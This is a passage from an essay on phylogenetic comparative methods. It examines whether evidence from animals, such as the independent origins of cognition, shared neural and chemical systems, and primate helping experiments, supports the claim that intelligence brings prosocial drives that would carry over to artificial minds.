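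Other traits may also have arisen on the branch, since a lineage can acquire many in 80 million years. If ten arose there and all persisted, they form 45 pairs, and every pair gives the same table, with a chi-square of 40. Tool use might depend on helping, a longer childhood, a change of diet or something that nobody recorded. Comparing the forty species can't show which, because all ten traits have exactly the same distribution.

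### Darwin's scenario and the unreplicated burst

Chi-square predictably fails here because it ignores the tree, but a standard test that uses the tree also fails. That test, which Mark Pagel published in 1994, compares two models of how a pair of traits evolves. The independent model has four rates, one for gaining and one for losing each trait. The dependent model has eight, because the rates for each trait can differ depending on whether the other trait is present. If the dependent model fits much better, the researcher concludes that the evolution of one trait affects that of the other.

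In *The Unsolved Challenge to Phylogenetic Correlation Tests for Categorical Characters* (2015), Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn described two patterns for which this test gives a significant result even though a single event produced the association. In *Darwin's scenario*, each trait arises once, on the same branch as the other, and all descendants keep both. For example, all mammals have milk and middle ear bones, and no other animals have either. Uyeda and colleagues point out that Darwin himself warned against inferring a connection from such a pattern.

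In an *unreplicated burst*, one of two traits arises once, and the other then changes often, but only within the clade that has the first. For example, mammals acquired their middle ear bones once, and external testes then evolved and disappeared repeatedly among mammals.

Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, repeated the demonstration. They generated 100 data sets for each pattern, using trees of 100 species with 40 to 60 in the special clade. They compared the models by Akaike weight, which divides support among the models as percentages after a penalty for extra parameters. The dependent model received an average of 92.52 per cent in Darwin's scenario and 99.96 per cent in the unreplicated burst. The independent model did not have the highest weight in any data set.

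Uyeda and colleagues worked out why this happens in Darwin's scenario. Let T be the total length of the tree and t the length of the branch on which both traits arose, and assume that each trait arises exactly once. If the traits are independent, each has a probability of t/T of arising on that branch, so the probability that both do is (t/T)². If one trait always brings the other, only one event has to occur on that branch, and the probability is t/T. The dependent model therefore makes the data T/t times as probable as the independent model does. On the tree of forty species, this ratio is twelve. The ratio depends only on branch lengths, and it grows whenever a researcher adds species that fit the pattern. When Uyeda and colleagues simulated Darwin's scenario on trees of twenty species, standard software gave results close to this formula.

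The cause is different in the unreplicated burst. The independent model has a single rate at which external testes can appear, which can't fit both the mammals, where they came and went, and all other animals, where they never appeared. The dependent model can have two rates, one for lineages with middle ear bones and one for lineages without them. Any other trait that distinguishes mammals would work equally well. Similarly, suppose one lineage became highly intelligent, its descendants varied a great deal in whether they shared food, and none of its relatives ever shared. Pagel's test would probably link sharing to intelligence, even though high intelligence had evolved only once.

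Uyeda and colleagues think the test's result in Darwin's scenario is not completely unreasonable, because two traits that arise together and then never appear or disappear anywhere else on a large tree are a real coincidence. But the calculation assumes that the researcher chose the traits without knowing how they were distributed, which rarely happens. Systematists look for traits that define a group, and a pair of defining traits will always produce Darwin's scenario. Similarly, people who ask whether intelligence goes with kindness already know that humans have a good deal of both.

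Sometimes a researcher can correct for this. *The Community Coevolution Model with Application to the Study of Evolutionary Relationships* tests whether pairs of genes occur in the same species. In a hundred simulations, pairs confined to one clade and pairs scattered over the tree both gave significant results, though the scattered pairs tended to score higher. Few of the one-clade pairs would have remained significant after a correction for the number of pairs tested. Geneticists can make that correction because they know how many pairs they tested, but nobody knows how many combinations of animal traits people considered and dropped before settling on intelligence and concern for others.

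### Attempts at a remedy

In *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, Gardner and Organ (2021) discuss hair and mammary glands, which each evolved once in mammals. A single origin of each trait doesn't support the idea that their evolution was correlated, yet Pagel's model does. Their simulations point to two causes. When a trait has changed only once or twice, the model estimates the rates of change poorly, and the comparison between models depends on those rates. Pagel's model also doesn't allow two traits to change at the same instant, so it implies that mammals passed through a stage with hair but no milk, or milk but no hair, although no species in the data has either combination. Some other models, which treat a yes-or-no trait as the visible result of an underlying continuous one, give this false support less often but still give it in some cases.

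Boyko and Beaulieu show that the data contain little information about these unseen stages. In one data set, varying the rates of leaving them from 0.1 to 100 changes per unit of time had almost no effect on the fit. When they added a model that leaves out the unseen combinations, it received 99.7 per cent of the support in Darwin's scenario and all of it in the unreplicated burst. This model treats the two traits as one composite trait, so it cannot be used to test whether one influences the other. That seems the right result for data with a single origin.

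Real data usually contain some exceptions, so Boyko and Beaulieu also altered Darwin's scenario by adding a few species with only one of the traits. With one species of each kind inside the clade, the evidence still favoured the dependent model over the independent one by about 78 to 1. The ratio fell to about 3 to 1 when they gave the independent model an extra, unobserved factor that can switch on somewhere in the tree and change the rates of both traits. They suggest that for mammals this factor could stand for "being a mammal". When they placed exceptions both inside and outside the clade, the evidence favoured the independent model by more than 4 to 1.

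Boyko and Beaulieu conclude that the false correlations come from an inadequate set of models, not from pseudoreplication. Their simulations support this explanation. But a better model only removes unjustified support for a correlation and can't supply the missing origins. Boyko and Beaulieu accept that data like these may not contain enough information to tell dependence from independence.

Uyeda and colleagues applied their remedy, which treats a one-off event as a rival explanation, to data from 22 species of lizard. An earlier study had found that the way a lizard escapes from predators explains its proportion of fast muscle fibres much better than the way it forages. But four of the species are horned lizards, which are unusual in many respects. Some squirt blood from their eye sockets, and many live largely on ants. Only one other species in the sample belonged to the same escape category,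 so the apparent effect of escape behaviour might have been mostly an effect of being a horned lizard.

To check, Uyeda and colleagues fitted a model that combines the escape hypothesis with an open search for sudden shifts anywhere on the tree, and estimates how much weight each deserves. The escape hypothesis received an intermediate weight, and the search found one well-supported shift, on the branch leading to the horned lizards. Escape behaviour does seem to matter, but the evidence for it is weaker than the original analysis suggested. When they added "something happened to the horned lizards" as a third explanation, it received the most weight.

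Humans create the same problem in comparisons of primates. They have by far the largest brains of any primate, and they help strangers far more than any other primate does. They also walk upright, cook and talk. If a correlation between brain size and helpfulness disappears when humans are left out, it is evidence only about humans.

A cruder method avoids the modelling. The researcher picks pairs of species that differ in both traits, making sure that the path through the tree joining one pair never overlaps the path joining another, and counts how often the traits differ in the same direction. *Correlation with a limited set of behavioral niches explains the convergence*, a study of spiders, uses these pairwise comparisons as a strict first test because they are relatively robust to pseudoreplication. In the forty-species example, any pair that differs must span the old split, so only one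 pair is possible. Even if every pair agrees, a two-sided sign test, the test for whether a coin is fair, needs six pairs to reach p = 0.03. *A final word* likewise recommends five or six origins of each trait.

Gardner and Organ recommend that researchers fix their hypothesis first and then choose groups in which the trait has changed as many times as possible. They also propose a *phylogenetic imbalance ratio* for judging whether a model suits the data. Where more origins do not exist, they advise looking for agreement with evidence from other fields, such as developmental biology. For example, many biologists think that mammary glands evolved from skin glands attached to hair follicles. If so, hair and milk are connected after all, but the evidence comes from embryos and tissues, and the number of mammal species is irrelevant. A defender of premise 2 could similarly look for a mechanism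 by which greater intelligence produces concern for others.

### How many times complex cognition evolved

The usual candidates for complex cognition come from six groups. The dates in the table are approximate because they are estimated from fossils and rates of genetic change, and the oldest could be wrong by tens of millions of years.

| Group | Examples of the evidence | Last common ancestor with humans |
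|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Chimpanzees make tools for catching termites; chimpanzees and orangutans recognize themselves in mirrors | 6–8 million years ago for chimpanzees, about 15 million for orangutans |
| Cetaceans | Bottlenose dolphins imitate sounds and actions and use individual whistles; some protect their snouts with sponges while foraging | About 90 million years ago |
| Elephants | Pairs coordinate to pull in food that neither can get alone; they remember many individuals | About 100 million years ago |
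| Corvids | New Caledonian crows make hooked tools; scrub jays move hidden food if another jay saw them hide it | About 320 million years ago |
| Parrots | Alex, a grey parrot, answered questions about colour, shape and number; captive Goffin's cockatoos make tools | About 320 million years ago |
| Cephalopods | Some octopuses carry coconut shells to use later as shelters; cuttlefish pass up food to wait for something better | Roughly 550–600 million years ago |

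Two groups that share a trait count as separate origins only if their last common ancestor lacked it, however old that ancestor is. For mammals, it seems likely that the ancestor did lack it. The last common ancestor of apes, dolphins and elephants also gave rise to shrews, hedgehogs and cattle, so if it had the trait that apes and dolphins share, a great many of its descendants must have lost it. The case for separate origins is stronger still for cephalopods, whose other relatives include clams and snails.

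The table probably contains six origins at most. Humans don't add a seventh, because they are great apes and most likely inherited their basic abilities from the same ancestor as chimpanzees. Corvids and parrots may not be fully separate origins, because they belong to neighbouring branches of the bird tree that split perhaps 60 million years ago, and their common ancestor may already have had some of the relevant abilities. But octopuses and cuttlefish have evolved separately for more than 200 million years, so cephalopods might count as two origins. All six groups also inherited some of the same genes and nerve cells, so even separate origins aren't completely independent.

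Six origins are just enough for a two-sided sign test to reach p < 0.05. If we compared each group with a less intelligent relative and the more intelligent group showed more concern for others every time, p would be 0.03. But most octopuses live alone, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. If octopuses show no more concern for one another than snails do, that comparison is a tie and the test drops it, leaving five pairs and a p-value of 0.06. If one of the six comparisons instead favored the less intelligent group, p would be 0.22.

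The list may also be biased because, as with milk and middle ear bones, the candidates were not drawn at random. People tend to notice intelligence in animals that live in groups and interact with humans, so a clever solitary animal may attract less research.

### How the definition changes the count

The number of origins of "complex cognition" depends on how one defines the term. If it means learning from experience, nearly every animal with a brain has it, and much of that ability may go back to a few very old origins, or even one.

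If the trait is *general intelligence*, the test is whether individuals that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review animal studies and find them consistent with general intelligence in both rodents and primates, though they want further tests before such a pattern is treated as proof. If the finding holds, the simplest explanation is that rodents and primates inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Mice and chimpanzees would then count as one origin. Apes would have more of an old trait, and the relevant evidence would be about how the trait varies in degree rather than how many times it arose.

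Narrower tests change which animals belong on the list. Testing for self-recognition in a mirror adds magpies and, on disputed evidence, the cleaner wrasse, a small fish. Testing for the ability to learn new sounds by imitation adds hummingbirds, bats and seals but nearly excludes chimpanzees. Requiring animals to make tools rather than just use them probably removes the cephalopods. If someone adjusts the definition until only sociable animals qualify, the list can't be used to test whether the trait is linked to sociability.

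Language counts as a single origin, because no other living species has a grammar that can combine words into an unlimited number of sentences. Neanderthals may have had language, but if so they probably inherited it from an ancestor they shared with modern humans. All eight billion speakers and some seven thousand languages go back to changes in one lineage after it split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. Upright walking, cooking and shared care of children appeared in the same lineage over the same few million years, so any two of these traits fit Darwin's scenario. Counting species cannot show whether language depended on unusual concern for others, made it possible, or simply arose in the same lineage.

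Science also counts as one origin. People in several parts of the world worked out astronomy and mathematics, partly by borrowing from each other, which is Galton's problem again. Even if some of these traditions began separately, the people who started them had the same kind of brain, the same long childhood and the same dependence on a group, so they provide no example of a scientist with different motives. This matters for the conclusion about artificial minds because the machines people worry about could do science and engineering. Crows and octopuses evolved problem-solving separately, but only one lineage in the sample has reached the level of ability that the conclusion concerns.

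## What separately evolved intelligent animals still share

Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor did not, so flight counts as having two independent origins. However, both lineages formed their wings from a front leg inherited from that ancestor, with one upper bone, two lower bones and a set of digits, so the wings are only partly independent. The six groups with complex cognition present a similar difficulty. Each probably became intelligent on its own, but they all started with some of the same parts, which may have influenced how the animals came to treat one another.

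### Deep homology and the genes behind eyes

Traits show *deep homology* when they evolved separately but are built from genes, cells or circuits inherited from a common ancestor. The standard example is the eye. A fly has compound eyes, made up of hundreds of small units that each have a lens. Mice and octopuses have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a retina. The last common ancestor of all three probably had little more than a patch of light-sensitive cells, so complex eyes evolved separately in each lineage.

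In the 1990s, geneticists found that the three kinds of eye have more in common than their anatomy suggests. Flies with a damaged copy of a gene called *eyeless* grow small eyes or none. Mice have a closely related gene, *Pax6*, and a mouse with two damaged copies develops neither eyes nor a nose. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on *eyeless* in parts of fly larvae where it is normally inactive, and the adult flies had extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The mouse gene also produced extra eyes, and these were compound eyes like a fly's, so it had set off the fly's own programme for making an eye.

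Flies, mice and octopuses therefore inherited this genetic switch and opsins, the proteins that change shape when light hits them. They didn't inherit a lens. Vertebrate lens proteins evolved partly from proteins that protect cells against heat, while those of octopuses and squid evolved from an enzyme that clears toxins. In the vertebrate retina, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a blind spot, but in octopuses they run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot.

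The number of independent cases these eyes provide depends on the question. Several lineages acquired a lens separately, so these eyes are good evidence that a lens is useful to animals that live by sight. All of them got their opsins from one source, though, which makes them poor evidence that eyes everywhere would use opsins. Even the shared switch, *Pax6*, is hard to interpret, because it also helps to build the nose and parts of the brain. The common ancestor may have used it for sense organs in general.

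Premise 2, that the pattern in animals reflects a real link between intelligence and prosocial drives, could fail in a similar way. Suppose an ancient animal had a learning circuit that also happened to make the company of others rewarding. Each lineage that later enlarged this circuit would become cleverer and more sociable. The link would then have originated only once, even though high intelligence evolved several times.

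### Bird and mammal brains

Crows and apes are the most useful pair for checking this, because biologists know a lot about both kinds of brain. The *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain, matters most for complex cognition. In mammals most of it is the neocortex, a sheet of cells in six layers. Birds have no such sheet, and most of their pallium is clusters of cells. Yet both pass sensory information through a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. The second combines them, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. Either the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had this circuit or it evolved at least twice.

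Three papers in one February 2025 issue of *Science* addressed this question. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues reasoned that an inherited circuit should develop similarly in all the animals that have it. They injected chick and gecko embryos with a compound that marks newly formed neurons, and later located the marked neurons. In the largest part of the chick pallium, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, but in the mouse neocortex other neurons form before them. In the hyperpallium, another region of the chick pallium, neurons that formed at the same time were spread over all three stations of the circuit, whereas in mice when a neuron forms largely determines its role.

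One of the gecko's circuits develops like the chick's, but another seems to develop in the same order as the mouse's, so geckos and mice may have inherited something that birds later changed. The gecko results come from only eight embryos.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons that had formed early. Some neurons are excitatory, meaning they make other neurons more likely to fire, and others are inhibitory. When the researchers sorted both species' cells together, four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, while all four inhibitory groups were mixed.

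The other two papers used different methods and found much the same division. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued the cells of the chicken pallium and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly every inhibitory type had a clear counterpart in mice, as did several excitatory types in and around the hippocampus, which animals use for memory and navigation. Most of the other excitatory types had diverged.

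In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) studied *enhancers*, the stretches of DNA that control which cells a gene is active in. They trained separate deep learning models on human, mouse and chicken brains to predict a cell's type from the DNA sequences accessible in it. They gave the human and mouse models the hundred most distinctive sequences from each type of chicken cell. The models matched the chicken's non-neuronal cells to the mammalian ones almost one to one. Inhibitory neurons were also very similar across species, while excitatory neurons varied.

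All three papers found one partial exception among the excitatory neurons. Cells in the mesopallium, a region of the bird brain, resemble cells in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. This resemblance might be a trace of shared ancestry, but it can't prove it alone. Zaremba and colleagues found that two regions of the chicken pallium start out differently in the embryo and end up with very similar patterns of gene activity. If cells can converge like this within one brain, they could also converge between species.

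Birds and mammals inherited most of their inhibitory neurons and some of their hippocampal cells from a common ancestor, and probably evolved their main sensory circuits separately. The second conclusion is less secure because it assumes that inherited circuits keep developing in the same way, and evolution can change how an embryo builds a structure without changing the structure much. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot rule out an inherited circuit, and favour convergence as the simpler explanation. Their argument also relies on matching regions of the embryonic pallium across species, and *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a long-standing debate about how many such regions there are. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, the circuits are also wired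 differently in birds, where the neurons that combine signals send more feedback and some of the input neurons connect directly to a region that helps control movement.

Marco Grillo, who worked on the chick and gecko study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). In this comparison, the inherited cells correspond to the bones of the front leg. The only bird in the three papers is the chicken, and most of their mammal data come from mice. Neither species is on the list of intelligent animals. Whatever made crows and apes exceptional was added later to brains that already contained these inherited cells.

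The origin of social motives matters as much to the coupling claim as the origin of intelligence. Vertebrates have a set of connected brain regions, including parts of the amygdala and hypothalamus, that regulate mating, parenting, aggression and other social behaviour. *Serotonergic activation during courtship and aggression in the brown anole, Anolis sagrei* describes this network as conserved across several classes of vertebrates. A crow and a chimpanzee may therefore count as two cases of increased intelligence but only one case of this network. If intelligence made both animals more helpful, that effect might depend on the network and might not appear in a mind without it.

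A defender of premise 2 can reply that solitary lizards have the network too, so having it does not make an animal helpful. Something else must explain why some vertebrates help more than others, and intelligence could be part of the explanation. This reply is fair for vertebrates, but it doesn't extend the link between intelligence and helping to minds that lack the network, as premise 3 requires.

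### Octopuses and MDMA

Octopuses don't have the vertebrate network. They are more closely related to snails than to humans, according to The Scientist's *Octopuses on ecstasy reveal commonalities with humans*. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. An octopus has about half a billion neurons, most of them in its arms. In the part of the brain it uses for learning, connections between neurons strengthen with use, as in the mammalian hippocampus, but through a different molecular mechanism.

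The octopus brain still evolved from inherited parts. Its neurons send electrical signals and communicate across synapses, using transmitters that vertebrates also use, such as glutamate, dopamine and serotonin. The octopus genome, which Caroline Albertin and colleagues published in 2015, contains 168 genes for protocadherins, a family of proteins that help neurons recognize one another. Mammals have fewer than half as many, but still far more than most invertebrates. The same inherited gene family seems to have expanded separately in both lineages.

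In *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, Edsinger and Dölen (2018) asked whether social behaviour might also rely on an inherited system. They used MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people feel friendly and close to others, largely by raising serotonin levels between neurons. It does this by binding to a protein that normally clears serotonin away. The octopus version of the protein has a very similar binding site, so the drug could be expected to act on it.

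The experimenters put an octopus in the middle chamber of a three-chamber tank. One side chamber held an object and the other held a male octopus that the first octopus already knew, each inside a plastic container with holes. The experimenters recorded where the first octopus spent its time, then bathed it in water containing MDMA and tested it again. All four octopuses tested in this experiment spent more time near the male after the drug than before it.

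This is weak evidence, because if the drug did nothing and each animal was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The order of the trials is a bigger problem. In their commentary on *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission*, Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) report that every octopus had its trial without the drug first and then met the same male again after taking it. An octopus might have approached more readily the second time because it had got used to the tank or the male. A better test would give half the animals plain seawater before the second trial. The result also concerns social approach rather than prosociality, because sitting near a caged octopus doesn't benefit the caged animal.

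If the result holds up, octopuses and humans would share an old system for social approach and count as one case of it. The Marine Biological Laboratory, where Edsinger worked, inferred in a statement that serotonin has regulated social behaviour for at least 500 million years. This would not help premise 2, because the ancestor that had the system was a simple animal, so intelligence cannot have produced it. The octopus lineage would also have kept this system and become highly intelligent while remaining mostly solitary.

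The inference from a shared molecule to a shared social function is doubtful, however, because animals use serotonin for so many things. *Extrasynaptic exocytosis and its mechanisms* lists feeding in roundworms, dominance in lobsters and fighting in flies. *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* reports that a serotonin injection can make a slightly smaller crayfish willing to take on a dominant rival again, while a larger crayfish reacts in the opposite way. *Role of serotonin in fish reproduction* reports that serotonin mainly reduces aggression in bony fish. Octopuses and vertebrates could therefore easily have evolved the link between serotonin and social approach separately. They would then be two cases that use the same inherited chemical, much as different lineages evolved their own lenses but use the same opsins.

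### Oxytocin and its relatives

In mice, serotonin's effect on sociability depends on oxytocin. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in Drug-Induced Reward* describes a 2013 experiment by Dölen and colleagues, which tested whether mice learn to prefer a place where they have had company. Mice learn this preference only if oxytocin triggers the release of serotonin in the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes reward. When the experimenters blocked one type of serotonin receptor there, the mice no longer developed the preference.

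Oxytocin and its close relative vasopressin are chains of nine amino acids. In mammals, oxytocin helps with birth, the release of milk and the bond between mother and young, while vasopressin regulates the body's water and influences territorial behaviour. Their genes are copies of a single gene that duplicated early in vertebrate history. Most invertebrates with a member of this family have only one, though octopuses have two. Injecting an earthworm with its own version makes it start laying eggs, and male roundworms without theirs mate clumsily. The family is therefore older than maternal care in mammals or intelligence in any lineage, and its early uses probably had more to do with reproduction and water balance than with concern for others.

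Lake, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Distribution of Vasotocin, Oxytocin, Dopamine, and Serotonin*, mapped four signalling chemicals in the brains of two Australian skinks, one that lives in families and one that is solitary. Both species have oxytocin and vasotocin, the reptile counterpart of vasopressin, so having these chemicals isn't enough to make an animal social. The difference in social behaviour may depend on where the receptors are and how the circuits connect.

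The chemicals may not even be essential for bonding. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and many experiments had suggested that they need oxytocin to do so. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred voles without working oxytocin receptors and found that they still formed pairs and raised young. Voles may have evolved more than one mechanism for the same attachment, or these voles may have compensated for the loss as they developed. Either way, finding the same peptide in two caring species isn't enough to show that they inherited their care from a common ancestor.

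### Comb jellies and the origin of neurons

Octopuses inherited their neurons from an ancestor they share with vertebrates, but comb jellies may have evolved theirs separately. Comb jellies are transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, and they have nerves and muscles but no brain. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues published the genome of one species, the sea gooseberry. The animal lacks many of the genes that other animals use to build neurons. It also seems unable to use serotonin, dopamine and several other common transmitters, though it probably uses glutamate. Moroz and colleagues proposed that neurons evolved twice, once in comb jellies and once in the lineage that led to jellyfish, insects and vertebrates.

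The case that neurons evolved twice depends partly on which animals split off first. Comb jellies have neurons, but sponges don't. If comb jellies were the first to split from all other animals, either neurons evolved twice or sponges lost them. If sponges split off first, neurons need only have evolved once, after that split. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared which genes sit together on the same chromosomes and concluded that comb jellies were first. In 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King concluded that sponges were.

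Evidence from the neurons themselves is also mixed. Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues (2023) used electron microscopes to reconstruct part of the nervous system of a young comb jelly. Many of its neurons were fused into one continuous net, with no synapses between them, which is very unusual among animals. This fits a separate origin of neurons, but comb jellies could also have inherited ordinary neurons that later fused. Other researchers found that comb jellies and jellyfish use similar small peptides as signals, which points to a common origin.

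If Moroz is right, comb jellies share less with humans than octopuses do, and they provide a second independent case of neuron evolution. They provide no evidence about whether intelligence brings prosocial drives, because no comb jelly is known to be particularly intelligent. Even if their neurons evolved separately, comb jellies would not be a fully independent case, because they share the genetic code, the same kinds of cell membrane and many ion channels with all other animals.

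### One biosphere

Two lineages could be unrelated and still not be independent cases, because common descent is only one source of correlation. Lineages can also be correlated because they evolve in response to each other or because they face the same conditions.

Octopuses are an example of interaction between lineages. In 1972 the zoologist Andrew Packard argued that cephalopods came to resemble fish in many ways because the two groups had competed in the same seas for hundreds of millions of years. After the ancestors of octopuses lost their protective shells, their descendants had to hide from or outwit fish, and later seals and dolphins. The intelligence of octopuses may therefore be partly a response to vertebrate brains. On land, parrots and many primates eat fruit, which evolved in flowering plants to attract animals that could find it and carry the seeds away.

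Common environment includes physics and chemistry, which are the same for every animal. Signals take time to travel along nerves, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so similar circuits may be efficient in any brain made of cells. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest this is why birds and mammals converged. They simulated networks that grew in the order observed in chicks or in mice, and both networks developed similar patterns of activity. Common environment also includes historical events, such as the mass extinction 66 million years ago that killed off the large dinosaurs. The lineages that led to apes, elephants, dolphins, crows and parrots all diversified afterwards.

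The phylogenetic methods of Felsenstein and his successors correct only for descent, because they assume that lineages evolve independently after they split. An analysis rooted at the common ancestor of octopuses and dolphins therefore gives them a correlation of zero, even though dolphins eat octopuses. Biologists have built models in which species that meet can make each other's traits more or less similar. But these models require knowing which species met and when, and nobody knows this for most of the history of intelligent animals.

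Researchers can correct for some differences in environment by adding them to the analysis. For example, they can compare species with similar food supplies. A phylogenetic correction may also remove some environmental effects by accident, because close relatives tend to live in similar places. But no analysis of animals on Earth can correct for a condition that all of them share, because researchers can only estimate a condition's effect by comparing cases that have it with cases that don't.

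The formula for equally correlated species shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, in a large population of minds from many biospheres, a fraction c of the variation in some trait, such as how much prosociality goes with a given level of intelligence, comes from differences between biospheres. Any two minds from the same biosphere then have a correlation of at least c. If Earth has six origins of high intelligence that are otherwise independent, replacing r with c in the formula gives their effective sample size for estimating the population average. This is 2.7 if c is 0.25, 1.7 if c is 0.5 and 1.1 if c is 0.9.

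Nobody knows the value of c, and we can't learn it from animals on Earth, because they all come from one biosphere. For questions only about life on Earth, c doesn't matter, because Earth's biosphere is part of what those questions are about. But for premise 3, c could matter more than the number of origins.

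## What comparative experiments show about intelligence and prosociality

If greater intelligence made animals more helpful, the more intelligent species in most pairs of related species would help more. To check this, researchers need a measure of helping that works for many species. For years they used a mixture of token games, sliding trays and food-sharing tests, and small changes in procedure could reverse a result. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues, 2016) reports no clear link between how closely a primate is related to humans and how readily it helps. It also warns that many of the tests are hard for animals to understand, so an animal that passes up the generous option may be selfish or may not know how the tray works.

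### The group service test

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave 24 groups from 15 primate species the same standard test of *proactive prosociality*. This is help that an animal offers spontaneously, not in response to begging or signs of need. The species were two lemurs, seven monkeys from Central and South America, two macaques and four apes, including humans. The human groups were kindergarten children in Zurich, aged four to seven.

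A board with a food bowl stood outside the cage on sloping rails. An animal could pull the board within reach by a handle, but the board slid back as soon as the animal let go. During training, the bowl was next to the handle, so an animal could hold the handle with one hand and take the food with the other. For the test, the experimenters moved the bowl more than two arm's lengths from the handle. An animal that pulled the handle could then get food only for another animal, and had to leave the spot nearest the food to do so.

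Each group had five test sessions of 70 trials. These alternated with five control sessions in which the bowl stayed empty, to identify animals that pulled the handle for fun. After every fifth trial, the experimenters put food back beside the handle once to check that the animals still wanted it. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which an animal received food. Food counted only if it came from an animal that pulled significantly more often in test sessions than in control sessions. Before those last two sessions, the group had already been through 210 trials in which pulling never fed the animal that pulled.

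If a group was still providing food in more than 40 per cent of trials, the experimenters covered the bowl with a fine mesh and repeated the sessions. An animal that pulled to feed others should gradually stop, while one that couldn't resist pulling toward visible food should continue. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, a follow-up with additional conditions, argues that marmosets pull to feed others.

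### Which traits predicted helping

Burkart and colleagues compared several explanations for why some species help more than others. Helping might require intelligence, which they estimated from overall brain size because brain size correlates with performance in cognitive tests among nonhuman primates. It might require self-control, which some researchers link to living in groups that split and merge. It might also come from tolerance at meals, hunting together, strong bonds between particular group members, or *allomaternal care*, which is care of the young by anyone other than the mother, including the father.

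They fitted a separate phylogenetic regression for each trait and ranked the regressions by AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, with a correction for small samples. Lower scores are better. The table shows how much higher each trait's score was than the best trait's score.

| Trait | AICc difference without humans | AICc difference with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
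| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds among females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds among males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and merge | 23.8 | 29.4 |

A difference of 19.9 means that the data favour allomaternal care over brain size by about 21,000 to 1, if the tree and the model of evolution are right. On its own, brain size had a weak negative effect among the nonhuman primates, so species with larger brains tended to help less. When Burkart and colleagues put allomaternal care in the same model as brain size, only care had a significant effect. The same happened with pair bonds and with social tolerance.

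Brain size remained a poor predictor of helping when humans were included. The children's scores were less than one standard deviation from the line that Burkart and colleagues had fitted to shared child care and helping in the other primates, so humans helped about as much as their level of shared child care would predict. The most helpful of the other primates were marmosets and tamarins, whose brains weigh around ten grams, compared with about 1,300 grams for a human brain. Because there were very helpful species at both ends of the range of brain sizes, a line based on brain size was bound to fit badly.

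Comparisons within groups gave the rival explanations no more support. Male chimpanzees did not feed one another more than they fed females, though they should have if bonds between males had produced the helping. Breeding pairs of marmosets fed each other less often than expected by chance. Lion tamarin pairs did favour each other, but when the experimenters removed the breeding female for a session, the rest of the group still provided food in 90 per cent of trials.

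### How many origins the primate result has

Fifteen species is a respectable sample for an experiment of this kind, but it includes far fewer independent origins of extensive shared care. In *cooperative breeding*, group members other than the parents help to raise the young. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, note that among primates only humans and callitrichids (marmosets and tamarins) do this. The three callitrichid species in the sample most likely inherited cooperative breeding from one ancestor, which leaves two independent origins, or one if humans are excluded.

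The phylogenetic regression that Burkart and colleagues used can't fully solve this problem. In most of their analyses λ, the number that scales the effect of ancestry, was low or zero, and they infer that ancestry made little difference. But λ measures only the resemblance between relatives that the fitted trait doesn't explain. If the ancestor of the callitrichids became both more caring toward infants and more generous with food, for unrelated reasons, and its descendants kept both traits, a line fitted to the data would pass close to all of them. Little resemblance would be left to explain, so λ would be near zero even though the association had arisen only once.

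This would be another case of Darwin's scenario. Like the horned lizards, callitrichids are unusual in many ways. They are very small, most of them usually bear twins, and they have claws on nearly all their fingers and toes. Any of these features would separate them from the other monkeys in the sample about as well as cooperative breeding does.

The other species still provide some evidence, because allomaternal care is a matter of degree. Siamang fathers carry older infants, for example, while chimpanzee mothers get little help. A fair test would leave out the callitrichids and humans and check whether species with more allomaternal care still help more.

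The negative effect of brain size also probably depends largely on one lineage of small, generous monkeys, so it doesn't show that larger brains make primates less kind. Nor does it rule out a modest positive effect, which would be hard to detect in fourteen species. But that lineage does show that a primate can feed its companions unasked without having a large brain.

### The dispute over cooperative breeding

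Burkart and colleagues explain their result by the *cooperative breeding hypothesis*. Helpers have to look for opportunities to feed infants that are not their own, so natural selection favors a motive to do so, which then extends to other group members. In humans, this motive would have been added to the considerable intelligence our ancestors shared with other apes. According to the hypothesis, cooperative breeding also improves social learning and can eventually lead to larger brains.

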